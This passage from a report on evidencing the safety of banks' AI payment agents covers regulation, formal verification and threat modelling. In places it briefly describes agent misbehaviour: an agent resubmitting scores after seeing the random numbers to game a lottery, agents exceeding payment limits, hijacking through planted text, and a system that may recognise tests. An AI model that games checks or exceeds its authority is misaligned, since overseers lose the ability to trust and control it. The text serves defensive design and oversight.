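### The four components of the assurance pillar

The OCC describes assurance as evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". A demonstration before launch cannot provide such evidence by itself.

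The first component is testing. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that the appropriate range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests may depend on how material the use is. The OCC does not prescribe a number of tests or a method. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* adds that the OCC encourages tests that account for false output, adversarial inputs, changes in the model's behaviour, and different responses to similar prompts.

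Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports the OCC's view that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary between runs. A single validation may also be insufficient if the bank or an outside supplier later changes the model or its prompts.

An examiner could discuss the scripted attacks on Santander's prototype under this component. But the paper does not name the language model, so the examiner could not tell whether the success rates would stay the same after a model update.

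On documentation and auditability, National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* advises banks to consider keeping records from which someone can reconstruct significant AI actions. For the €4,200 invoice, the bank would have to keep the text the agent read, the proposal, the verdict and the approval. A log of only completed transfers would omit blocked attempts, so a reviewer could not use it to work out how often the agent had tried to exceed its limits.

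Such records can be harder to produce than correct decisions. In Wang's results, every decision was correct but almost half of the expected records were missing. A bank with similar results might satisfy an examiner on testing but still have trouble with this component.

The third component, third-party and vendor risk, is part of assurance because many banks buy their agents. A bank that cannot test a supplier's agent, or see what it does, has little evidence to offer about it. The National Law Review article lists what the OCC encourages banks to consider:

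- how far the supplier's agents can reach into the bank's systems and customer data, and whether the bank can see what they do there
- whether the contract settles who is responsible for errors and for the resulting harm to customers
- whether the supplier must give notice before it makes a material change to the model
- whether the bank has the right to monitor, test, restrict or switch off the system.

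Notice of changes is particularly important for statistical evidence. If a supplier replaces the model without telling the bank, the bank may keep relying on test results that no longer describe the system it uses. Mayer Brown recommends that the contract state the agent's permitted actions and its thresholds for asking a person, though the OCC does not require this.

The last component is internal audit and independent challenge. The framework's general principle suggests more independent validation for higher-consequence uses, and Morrison Foerster notes that certain principles of model risk management may be instructive for AI systems. The April guidance can therefore help explain what a good challenge looks like, even though its scope excludes agents. Under that guidance, internal audit examines whether the validators worked rigorously and followed the bank's policies, and generally does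 not repeat the validation itself.

An internal auditor is independent of the team that built the agent but still works for the bank. The OCC's "assurance" can therefore consist entirely of work done inside the bank, and the examiner may be the first outsider to read it. That would not be enough under ISAE 3000, so a risk committee should not assume the word means the same thing in both documents.

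### Evidence about people, rare events and shutdowns

Several questions in the other pillars also call for evidence. The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it takes effect, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene. The employee who approves the €4,200 transfer is in the loop. Nobody approves payments below €1,000 in advance, so the company has a human on the loop for them only if someone actively watches the payments and can stop one in time.

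According to the National Law Review article, the OCC cautions that a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt what the system proposes. An approval that amounts to clicking a button may not provide meaningful oversight. An examiner could check some of this on paper, for example by reading job descriptions or counting the approvals each employee handles per hour, but could not tell from documents alone whether the employee would notice a changed account number. The OCC does not ask banks to run an experiment with reviewers.

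Morrison Foerster reports that performance monitoring may cover both average results and rare events that could cause material harm. An average can also hide a serious weakness when the event is not rare. For example, the framing attack on Santander's prototype succeeded far more often in payments monitoring than it did overall.

The OCC also recognises that an agent may do harm while running normally in the technical sense. For example, it may keep paying the wrong account even though servers respond and no error appears. For such cases, the framework mentions circuit breakers, rate limits on actions, fallback procedures and ways to suspend an agent. For more consequential uses, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the agent and recover. This test assumes the agent has already failed and measures how quickly staff and software respond, rather than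 how well the agent performs.

### What the OCC does not require

The framework creates no new duties. Steptoe reports that banks are not expected to use it to assess their own AI activities or risk management. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI. Most of the suggestions use "may" or "could". The framework does not require any proof, attack test, set number of runs or user study, and it sets no failure rate above which an agent must stop.

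A bank that has never tested its payment agent with simulated attacks has therefore not breached the framework. But the laws that apply to the bank's other activities also apply to the agent. If the agent misstates a fee to a customer, consumer protection law applies just as it would if an employee had misstated it. An examiner who finds weak controls over payments may also treat them as an unsafe or unsound practice under existing law. Examiners can use the framework to decide where to look, but they must rely on their powers under these other laws to order changes.

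Banks have a reason to prepare evidence anyway, because they can learn from the document what questions to expect. The National Law Review article on the risk tiers lists payment agents, real-time credit decisions and systems that release fraud holds as uses that may receive closer attention. The framework's flexible wording doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so one examiner may accept twenty attack tests for an agent while another asks for two thousand. The OCC calls the framework a living document and intends to update it regularly, so future versions may be more specific.

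### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act binds companies directly. A large company that breaches its duties for "high-risk" systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Whether these duties apply to a bank's agent depends on its task. In finance, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices for their life or health insurance. It expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

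The Act's list does not include an agent that pays a company's suppliers. It also seems to exclude the three settings in Santander's experiments (fraud detection, payments monitoring and business reviews). It would cover an agent that decides who receives a consumer loan. The Act's most detailed evidence requirements therefore do not apply to some agents that can move money, even though those agents would rank near the top of the OCC's scale.

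The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. The 2028 date is mostly irrelevant to banks.

Suppose a bank builds an agent to assess consumer loan applications and uses it under its own name. The bank is then both the provider, which must design and test the system properly, and the deployer, which must use it properly. Six articles determine most of the evidence the bank needs.

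Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. The bank must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before putting the system into service, the bank must also test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined before testing. For example, the bank could decide that the agent may wrongly reject at most 2 per cent of applicants who meet its lending rules. The Act does not specify an acceptable percentage, but the bank must choose one before it sees the results.

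Article 15 requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article lists several methods of attack, including manipulating training data and designing inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. This is a legal basis for requiring evidence from adversarial tests, but the article does not specify how skilled the test attacker must be or how many attempts to allow. A separate EU law on digital resilience in finance requires certain firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests.

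Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor its operation. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A stop button and a warning about automation bias are fairly easy to inspect. Evidence that loan officers reject bad recommendations would be much more convincing, but Article 14 does not expressly require a trial with them.

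Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, validation, incident reporting and accountability. If banks comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial law, the Act treats this duty as fulfilled, except for the parts on risk management, monitoring after launch and the reporting of serious incidents.

Under Article 43, a bank that provides a credit-scoring system checks for itself whether it meets these requirements. The bank examines its own quality management system and technical documentation, then declares that the system conforms, without involving an outside body. Authorities can demand the documents later, but a customer or risk committee cannot conclude from the declaration that anyone outside the bank has examined the evidence. This legally required assessment can therefore involve less independent checking than a voluntary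 audit. The bank must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, so replacing the language model could require a new one.

Harmonised standards are meant to translate these articles into technical detail. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC fell behind schedule, which was a main reason for postponing the duties. Their draft on quality management, prEN 18286, reached public consultation only in October 2025. Without a published reference, a bank can still assess its own credit-scoring agent, but it must make its own case that its tests satisfy words such as "appropriate" and "robust".

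### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The UK has relied mainly on existing financial rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, published its principles for model risk management in 2023. They took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The PRA's definition of a model includes qualitative inputs and outputs, so a language model fits it more easily than it fits the US definition of April 2026. The PRA expects monitoring and independent validation, but its principles are not law, and it did not write them for agents.

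The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat their customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra regulations for AI. Its Consumer Duty already requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether customers get them. Where appropriate, firms must also test customer communications before sending them. This testing rule is binding and comes closer to human-centred validation than most documents about AI, but it covers whether customers understand a message, not whether an employee notices a fraudulent payment.

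Singapore has addressed agents more directly. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions that cover AI agents. MAS would expect institutions to keep an inventory of their AI uses, assess how much each use matters, and apply controls such as testing, human oversight, monitoring and change management. MAS guidelines do not carry penalties, but failing to observe them can affect how MAS assesses an institution's risk. They therefore have more force than the US guidance of April 2026, under which non-compliance alone does not lead to criticism.

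In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a voluntary framework for agents in every sector. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and permissions, requiring human approval at important points, and testing agents before and after deployment. It also recommends checking whether human oversight remains effective over time, which is close to recommending that organizations collect evidence about the approvers.

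None of these authorities requires a mathematical proof or sets a numerical pass mark for an agent. The EU comes closest to a pass mark by requiring the provider to set thresholds in advance. A single figure for all agents would make little sense, since one wrong payment in a thousand may be tolerable for €20 refunds but not for €2 million transfers. But without any figure, a bank has to choose and defend its own limit.

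| Document | Force | Formal verification | Adversarial evidence | Statistical stability | Human-centred validation | Numerical pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US interagency guidance, April 2026 | Guidance; not enforceable and excludes agents | Not required | No specific attack tests | Validation and monitoring of covered models | Not required | None |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Guide for examiners; no new duties | Not required | Examiners may consider adversarial inputs and prompt injection | Examiners may consider repeated tests and monitoring | Examiners may consider whether reviewers can intervene; no trial required | None |
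| EU AI Act | Binding law for listed uses from 2 December 2027 | Not required | Resistance to attack required; method left open | Consistent performance and prior testing required | Effective oversight required; no trial prescribed | None; the provider sets thresholds |
| UK PRA principles | Supervisory expectations; not specific to agents | Not required | No specific attack tests for agents | Independent validation and monitoring | No trial prescribed | None |
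| UK FCA Consumer Duty | Binding rules; not specific to AI | Not required | Not specified | Monitoring of customer outcomes | Tests of customer communications where appropriate | None |
| MAS proposal, November 2025 | Proposed guidelines, without penalties | Not required | Testing in general; method left open | Testing, monitoring and change management | Human oversight; no trial prescribed | None |
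| IMDA framework, January 2026 | Voluntary | Not required | Testing in general; method left open | Testing before and after deployment | Checks on whether oversight remains effective | None |

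## What can formal verification prove?

None of the supervisors discussed above requires formal verification, but a mathematical proof, unlike tests, can show that a rule holds on every path the system can take, including paths nobody thought to test. The proof covers a mathematical description of the system, so it helps a bank only if the description matches the software and the rule matches what the bank wants.

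### From a written rule to running code

To verify a system formally, an engineer writes down the property to be proved, models the system, proves that the property holds throughout the model, and shows that the running code behaves as the model does.

The property to be proved is easy to misstate. The rule for the invoice agent is that no transfer above €1,000 leaves the account without an employee's approval. Under that wording, the agent could still change the account number after an employee approves a €4,200 transfer to a supplier. A more precise version requires an employee to have approved that amount and account before the transfer, and each approval to be used only once. This is a safety property, which means that something bad never happens. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, such as the payment of every approved invoice. Engineers usually want both,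 because an agent that never paid anyone would still satisfy the approval rule.

The model lists the system's possible states and the actions that move it between them. It leaves out most details, such as the layout of an invoice. It can also leave out the inner workings of the language model. The engineer instead assumes that the language model may propose any action at any time. If the property holds under that assumption, it holds whatever the language model does, even if an attacker controls it. Verification therefore suits the controls around an agent much better than the language model itself, since nobody can write down the correct response to every possible invoice.

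In the third step, software either visits every reachable state or checks a proof that a person or another program has written. The fourth step is often the weakest in published work on agents. Even a correct proof about a model is little evidence about code that behaves differently from the model.

### Commit before score before reveal

The lottery in Santander's prototype is small enough to check by hand. An outside service commits to random numbers before the agent scores and reveals them only afterwards.

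The model needs only three yes-or-no facts: committed, scored and revealed. State 100 means that the service has committed, but nobody has scored or revealed anything. The system starts in state 000, and each of the three actions changes one digit to 1. The property has two parts:

scored ⇒ committed, and revealed ⇒ scored

The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true". Without further rules, the three actions can happen in any of six orders, and the system can reach all eight states. Four of them (010, 001, 011 and 101) violate the property. A search would find this trace, among others:

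| Step | Action | State | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 000 | Holds |
| 1 | The service commits | 100 | Holds |
| 2 | The service reveals | 101 | Violated: revealed but not scored |
| 3 | The agent scores | 111 | Holds again |

All six orders end in state 111. An auditor who checked only that all three actions happened could not tell the correct order from the five wrong ones, so the search has to check every state along the way.

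The fix is to add guards, which are conditions that must be true before an action can happen. The guard "reveal only if scored = 1" removes the trace above, and "score only if committed = 1" removes the remaining bad orders. With both guards, the system can reach only the states 000, 100, 110 and 111. The property holds in all four, which is a complete proof for this model.

The proof still leaves a way to cheat. The model records only whether the agent has scored, but real software might accept revised scores. If the agent resubmits its scores after the reveal, when it knows the random numbers, the state remains 111 and the property still holds. The engineer can add a fourth fact, "late", which becomes 1 if a score arrives after the reveal, and require that it always stay 0. A search then finds the trace commit, score, reveal, score. Changing the guard to "score only if committed = 1 and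 revealed = 0" removes this trace.

The model also covers only one run. If the software repeats a failed run with the same random numbers, the agent may remember them from the first attempt, and only a model with two runs would reveal this problem. The model doesn't cover the cryptography either, because it assumes that the agent cannot work out the numbers from the commitment.

### What each method guarantees

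The search above is an example of model checking, in which software explores every state of a finite model. The process is largely automatic, and when a property fails, the software usually lists the steps that lead to the failure. The main difficulty is that each agent, log entry or time step added to the model multiplies the number of states.

Theorem proving avoids this by reasoning about all cases at once. A person, often with help from software, writes a proof, and a small trusted program checks each step. The proof can cover any number of agents or payments, but the work may take years.

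Automated policy analysis is narrower and much faster. Software translates a set of access rules into logic, and a program called a solver looks for any request that would break a stated property. A bank could use it to check whether its new payment rules permit anything the old ones prohibited.

Runtime verification checks the system while it runs. A monitor could record each commit, score and reveal, and stop the run if a reveal came too early. Property-based testing feeds many generated inputs to the real code and checks the same property each time.

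| Method | What it examines | What success means | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A finite model | The property holds in every reachable state of the model | Larger systems, and differences between model and code |
| Theorem proving | A model or the code itself | The property follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true |
| Automated policy analysis | A set of access rules | No possible request breaks the property | Sequences of requests, and false information in a request |
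| Runtime verification | The running system | The property has held so far in the observed run | Future runs, and anything the monitor cannot see |
| Property-based testing | The running code | None of the generated inputs broke the property | Inputs that the generator did not produce |

### Why the specification matters

In *Selection as Power*, published in March 2026, the Santander team describes a version of its prototype that learns from experience (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026). The system chooses one of seven financial AI agents for each task. An evaluator, which the team assumes never makes mistakes, gives +1 for a correct result and −1 for a wrong one. Agents that do well become more likely to be chosen again, so one may end up with nearly all the work.

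To prevent this, the software checks its settings after every update. If they fall outside a permitted set, it moves them back to the nearest permitted values, an operation called projection. Selection concentration, the highest average probability with which the system chooses any one agent, must never exceed a limit γ, where γ is less than 1.

A proof would be short. If every setting in the permitted set keeps concentration at or below γ, and the software returns to that set after every update, concentration cannot exceed γ. But the proof is only as useful as the value of γ, which the paper does not give. It lists a "maximum selection concentration bound" without a number, and a minimum exploration probability of 0.1 without explaining how the software applies it. That setting could mean several things:

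| Possible meaning of 0.1 | Calculation | Highest possible concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven agents keeps a probability of at least 0.1 | 1 − 6 × 0.1 | 0.400 |
| Each of two shortlisted agents keeps at least 0.1 | 1 − 0.1 | 0.900 |
| One choice in ten is random among all seven | 0.9 + 0.1/7 | 0.914 |
| One choice in ten is random between two shortlisted agents | 0.9 + 0.1/2 | 0.950 |

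The reported results, after 250 tasks at the higher of two learning speeds, rule out most of these readings:

| Setting | Final concentration without constraints | Final concentration with constraints | Share of steps in which a safeguard intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 1.000 | 0.942 | 0.4% |
| Payments monitoring | 0.985 | 0.950 | 18.8% |
| Business reviews | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0% |

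Only the last interpretation is consistent with all three results. In the business reviews, concentration passed 0.4 without any intervention, so the software was not enforcing a limit of 0.4. In payments monitoring, concentration ended at exactly 0.950 after about 47 interventions, which suggests a limit close to that value. The limit could come from random choices between two agents, or the unstated maximum could have been 0.95.

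A risk committee that reads "minimum exploration 0.1" and "seven agents" might wrongly conclude that no agent can receive more than 40 per cent of the work. At a concentration of 0.950, one agent would receive about 238 of every 250 tasks. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz can accurately call this bounded, but few people would consider it a meaningful division of authority. The business reviews provide no evidence about the constraint, because it was never triggered.

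Choosing a lower γ would not be enough, because concentration seems to be an unsuitable measure. One comparison system uses a fixed ranking and learns nothing. According to the paper, a single agent dominates the system's actual choices from early on, resulting in a monoculture. Yet the system's final concentration in fraud detection was 0.268, almost the same as the 0.269 of the original static design. A proof that concentration stays below 0.3 would therefore not have ruled out the monoculture.

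The fixed ranking was also more accurate than either learning method. It was correct in 71.1 per cent of fraud tasks, compared with 67.9 per cent for constrained learning and 68.1 per cent for unconstrained learning. These percentages are converted from average rewards. The constraint therefore reduced accuracy only slightly.

A more useful property might be that, for every task with at least three eligible agents, the system chooses no agent with a probability above 0.6. This property sets a numerical limit, applies to each task rather than to an average, and excludes cases where earlier filters leave a single candidate. The paper lists theoretical analysis among its contributions but states no theorem and gives no proof.

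### Proofs about single decisions

Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon released in 2023 for writing access rules, is among the most thoroughly verified tools now used to control agents. A Cedar rule might permit an agent to make transfers below €5,000 from one account. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, can check their tool calls against such rules.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) describes how Amazon's engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs, and proved properties such as "a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it". They wrote the production code separately, in another programming language, and compared it with the model by giving both the same randomly generated inputs. The proofs uncovered four bugs in the component that checks whether rules are well formed, and random testing uncovered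 another 21 in various parts of Cedar.

Proofs and testing complement each other. Testing found most of the bugs, and proofs about the model could not find mistakes that existed only in the production code. But random tests alone could not have shown that a prohibition always takes priority.

Cedar evaluates one request at a time, which limits what proofs about its rules can cover. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with 500 transfer requests, each acceptable on its own. A control with no memory of earlier requests approved all 500, while one that took them into account approved only two. An application can give Cedar a count of earlier transfers, but the proofs about Cedar do not establish that the count is correct.

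### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Agent Control Protocol (ACP) keeps a record of an agent's past requests and denials. It gives every request a risk score from 0 to 100. A payment starts at 35 points, and a sensitive account adds 15. ACP approves requests that score up to 39, sends those that score from 40 to 69 to a person, and denies the rest. Repeated requests add points, and three denials within ten minutes temporarily block the agent.

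Fernandez described a simplified version of these rules in TLA+, a language for modelling systems as states and steps. The model checker TLC then searched for violations of eleven safety properties, such as "a blocked agent receives only denials". In the single-agent model, it also checked four properties about how the system develops over time.

| Agents | Maximum log entries | Different states found | Safety properties | Properties over time |
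|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3,147,864 | All held; search complete | All held |
| 2 | 6 | 27,648,560 | All held; search complete | Violation reported, but no trace |
| 2 | 11 | 4,294,930,695 | No violation before the disk filled | Not established |

Fernandez attributes the reported violation to the size of the model, since two agents can fill a six-entry log before either makes enough requests to trigger a denial. This explanation is plausible, but TLC ran out of memory before producing the trace that would confirm it.

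The complete two-agent result covers logs of up to six entries. The largest run, which the abstract describes as verifying two-agent safety, stopped before finishing, after ten and a half hours, when it had filled 584 gigabytes of disk space. TLC found no violation among more than four billion states in that run, which is impressive evidence, but an incomplete search cannot rule one out.

Some properties were almost certain to hold. In the basic model, nobody can delete a log entry because the model has no action for deleting one. Fernandez acknowledges that identical requests receive identical scores because the scoring formula uses only the request. The larger model's properties about blocking and repetition are more informative.

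One of these properties does not match the published scoring rules. The single-agent model denies every request after an agent's fourth, whatever the score, and TLC confirmed that the agent cannot continue indefinitely. The scoring rules contain no such override. If an agent has no earlier denials, repetition adds at most 35 points. An agent that keeps reading public data starts at 0, so if no other risk factor applies, it never reaches the 40 points that would send its request to a person. In one of Fernandez's experiments, the software approved eleven such reads in a row. Endless reading of public data may be harmless, but the checked property does not describe what the software does.

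The same experiment exposed a different flaw. A transfer after the eleven reads scored 70 instead of 50, so the software denied it rather than sending it to a person. Harmless activity in one area had affected an unrelated decision. TLC did not catch this because no property required the two to be separate. Fernandez corrected the scoring and confirmed the fix by experiment, but left model checking of the corrected version for future work, so the published model covers the older version.

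The model also leaves out most of the agent's history and context such as whether a request arrives outside office hours. Fernandez connects the model to the code through 73 signed test cases and five sequences of requests, which run whenever the code changes. These tests are useful evidence that the code follows the model, but they fall far short of proving it. Fernandez avoids the phrase "formally verified" and claims only to have checked selected properties within stated bounds.

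ACP's guarantees also depend on the database. Suppose the company limits the agent to €8,000 a day and two invoices for €4,200 arrive together. If both checks read the day's total as €0 before the system records either payment, both pass and the agent pays €8,400. Fernandez therefore assumes that the database handles simultaneous decisions as if they had happened one after another, and lists databases without this guarantee as a known limitation.

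A control may even keep all its properties because no sign of risk reaches it. In another experiment, ACP approved six of 20 requests, sent seven to a person and denied seven. Fernandez then added a filter that removed the risk information before the requests reached the enforcement point. ACP approved all 20 without breaking any of its rules, so a proof about the enforcement point would have remained valid.

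### Delegated authority and deleted records

Agents often delegate tasks to other agents, and an agent should not gain permissions that its delegator lacks. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes limiting each agent to the permissions shared by everyone in its chain of delegation. For example, if a manager may read invoices and make payments, but the planning agent may only read invoices, an agent working for the planner may also only read them. In set notation, the agent's authority is the intersection K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ, where each K is one participant's set of permissions.

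An intersection can never be larger than any of the sets being intersected, so the rule itself needs almost no proof, but showing that the code computes the intersection correctly requires evidence. Tallam generated 5,000 random delegation chains, and the code gave the correct answer for all of them. It also rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the delegating agent did not have. Tallam describes this as "property-based testing, not formal verification" and leaves a proof about the code for future work.

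The correctness test used chains of at most six links, although Tallam measured the software's speed on chains of up to 16. The test would have missed a fault that appeared only from the seventh link onwards. The experiment also simulated the agent and the surrounding security systems, so it could not reveal a way around the permission check.

Tallam's tests of the log are more revealing because one design failed. In that design, each record contained a digital fingerprint of the record before it, so deleting a record from the middle would break the chain. The software detected only 88.2 per cent of 2,000 random deletions. It missed deletions of the last record because no later record contained its fingerprint. Once the software also stored a separate signed statement of where the chain ended, it detected every deletion.

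A dishonest administrator would choose which records to delete, and might well choose the most recent payment. ACP's log uses the same kind of chain, but the model TLC checked does not include deletions, so TLC could not have found this weakness no matter how many states it explored.

### When the guarantee is a probability

It is unrealistic to guarantee that some properties always hold. For example, no enforcement point can guarantee that a language model has understood every instruction. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a probability to each guarantee. It is a position paper and reports no working system.

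An assume-guarantee contract specifies the conditions a component relies on and what it guarantees when they hold. Bensalem and colleagues divide an agent's controls into three layers, each of which guarantees what the next assumes. The first layer checks whether the plan follows the user's instructions and the rules. The second checks whether current conditions permit the plan, and the third controls its execution. Their example is a care robot, but a payment agent could have similar layers that check that the plan matches the invoice, check that the supplier records are current, and keep the transfer within its limits.

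If U, O and F stand for success in the three layers, the probability that all three succeed is:

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

Multiplying 0.99, 0.985 and 0.998 gives about 0.973, or roughly 268 failures in 10,000 payments. If the true middle value is four percentage points lower, the product falls to about 0.934, or roughly 663 failures. A small error in one layer can more than double the expected number of failures.

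If only the three layers' separate success rates are known, the paper calculates the minimum probability that all three succeed by adding the rates and subtracting 2. For example, rates of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.995 guarantee a probability of at least 0.965, even if failures in different layers are related.

Another formula in the paper is wrong as printed. It adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, in order to raise this minimum. Suppose that all three layers rely on the same language model and always fail together, in 10 per cent of cases. The system is then safe 90 per cent of the time, but the formula gives a minimum of 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.0. Adding the probabilities for only two of the three pairs would give a valid minimum, which is 0.9 in this case. The error is greatest when all three layers fail together, which Bensalem and colleagues warn may happen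 when the layers share a language model.

Nobody yet has reliable values to put into these formulas. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps, so standard methods that assume independent samples do not apply. Bensalem and colleagues add that a bank would have to re-estimate the probabilities whenever it replaced the language model.

### What proofs cost, and where verified systems fail

The best-known example of a proof about real code is for seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) presents a proof that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification requires. The code had about 8,700 lines, and the proof about 200,000. The proof took around 20 person-years, compared with roughly two for designing and writing the kernel. About nine of the 20 went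 into reusable methods and tools, and the team estimated that a similar kernel would take eight person-years in total.

Testing uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the proof began, and the proof uncovered another 144. But the 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors.

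Proofs are still worth considering for agents despite the effort they take, because an enforcement point for payments could be much smaller than a kernel. That effort is a reason to keep the enforcement point small and separate from the rest of the software. It is also a reason to prefer rules that change rarely, because a change to verified code may require changes to its proof.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three formally verified research systems in which several computers coordinate their work, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connected the verified part to the outside world, such as the network or the disk. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools.

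The researchers found no mistakes in the verified coordination methods, though they would have expected some in unverified systems. The proofs worked, but only for what they covered. For the invoice agent, the equivalent weak points would be the code that reads the supplier's account number, passes the proposal to the enforcement point and sends the approved payment to the bank. A tester with limited time should probably start there.

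### Could proofs cover more than the controls?

Some researchers want guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world as well as about its permissions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be absolute or a limit on the probability of harm.

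Their main argument is that tests cannot rule out rare but disastrous behaviour, especially in a system that might recognise a test. A proof does not depend on which situations the testers chose. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so an AI system could write proofs that people do not have to take on trust. This could remove much of the effort that made seL4 exceptional.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof concerns symbols and not the physical world. A guarantee about real events needs an accurate model of those events and accurate information about the initial conditions. Dickson doubts that anyone will soon have either for the most serious threats, such as the misuse of biology. Bensalem and colleagues similarly object that sensor errors and incomplete information weaken absolute guarantees in real environments,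 even when the proof is correct.

The disagreement is largely about how accurate a world model can be, which depends on the property being verified. A bank's ledger is already a digital record, so a model of "money leaves the account only after approval" can be almost exact. But whether an invoice is genuine depends on what happened at the supplier, which the ledger doesn't record. Proofs of limited properties are already practical. Bensalem and colleagues report that Agent-C, a system that uses a logic solver while a language model generates its actions, complied fully with rules about the order of actions in retail and airline tests.

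Even if AI wrote the proofs, someone would still have to choose the right property to prove. A program could easily prove that selection concentration in Santander's system stays below 1, but someone would have to notice that this property also allows a concentration of 0.950.

### Where certifiers already accept proofs

Aviation authorities have accepted formal proofs as part of the evidence for aircraft software for more than a decade. The standards body RTCA published DO-333 in 2011 as a supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for such software. DO-333 lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true, and developers must justify every assumption. They must still run some tests on the actual aircraft computer. Airbus had already replaced some tests of small program units with proofs for the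 A380.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven assurance levels. Level 6 requires a formal model of the product's security policy, and level 7 also requires a formal description of its functions and design. Even level 7 does not require a formal proof about the code, so the seL4 proof goes further in that respect. A licensed laboratory examines the developer's evidence, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work. Countries in the international recognition arrangement generally accept each other's certificates only up to level 2, so they may not fully recognize a level 7 certificate from abroad.

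Both schemes assess a particular version of a product for a defined use. The enforcement point of a payment agent could fit this pattern if it stayed separate from the language model, because the bank could then replace the language model without changing the verified part. The financial supervisors discussed earlier have no equivalent scheme for agents. A bank with such a proof would have to explain to its examiner which property the proof covers, which assumptions it depends on and how the bank knows the running code matches the formal model.

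## How should the adversary be modelled?

A formal proof can allow for a language model that proposes any action, but it still has to assume that nobody has stolen the signing keys, altered the supplier records or bribed the employee who approves payments. A threat model lists such assumptions and describes the attacker. Without one, saying that the controls withstood attack means very little, because almost any control can withstand a weak enough attacker.

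### The parts of a threat model

The attacker's goal has to be specific enough that two people would agree on whether an attack achieved it. "Steal money" is too vague, but "at least one payment reaches an account that the supplier does not own" would do. Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the system, and access is what they can read or change. The budget includes time, money, skill and the number of attempts. Some attackers can also adapt, observing each result and changing the next attempt. The last part of a threat model lists everything the analysis assumes to be safe.

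| Part | A fraudster who targets the invoice agent | The adversary in Santander's threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One payment reaches the fraudster's account | The agent's preferred candidates reach the person who decides |
| Knowledge | Invoice format and supplier names, perhaps the €1,000 approval limit | The whole architecture, the governance rules and the selection mechanisms |
| Access | Can send invoices but cannot log in to any system | Scores candidates and writes reasons but cannot change the rules |
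| Budget | For example, 200 invoices over three months | Unlimited computation; no stated limit on runs |
| Adaptation | Learns which invoices the company paid and changes the next one | Learns from the outcomes of earlier runs |
| Assumed safe | Supplier database, signing keys, the approving employee | Cryptography, outside systems, the source of randomness, the human decision-maker; agents do not collude |

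Giving the adversary full knowledge does not by itself make a test severe, because a fraudster who knows little but has 200 attempts and clear feedback may do better than an insider who knows everything but can try only once.

### What Santander's exclusions remove from the claim

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz treat the scoring agent itself as the adversary. It need not be malicious, but it pursues its own objective and exploits any freedom the architecture leaves it. The threat model also covers an outsider who hijacks the agent with planted text, provided they change nothing else, because they would have the same powers as the agent.

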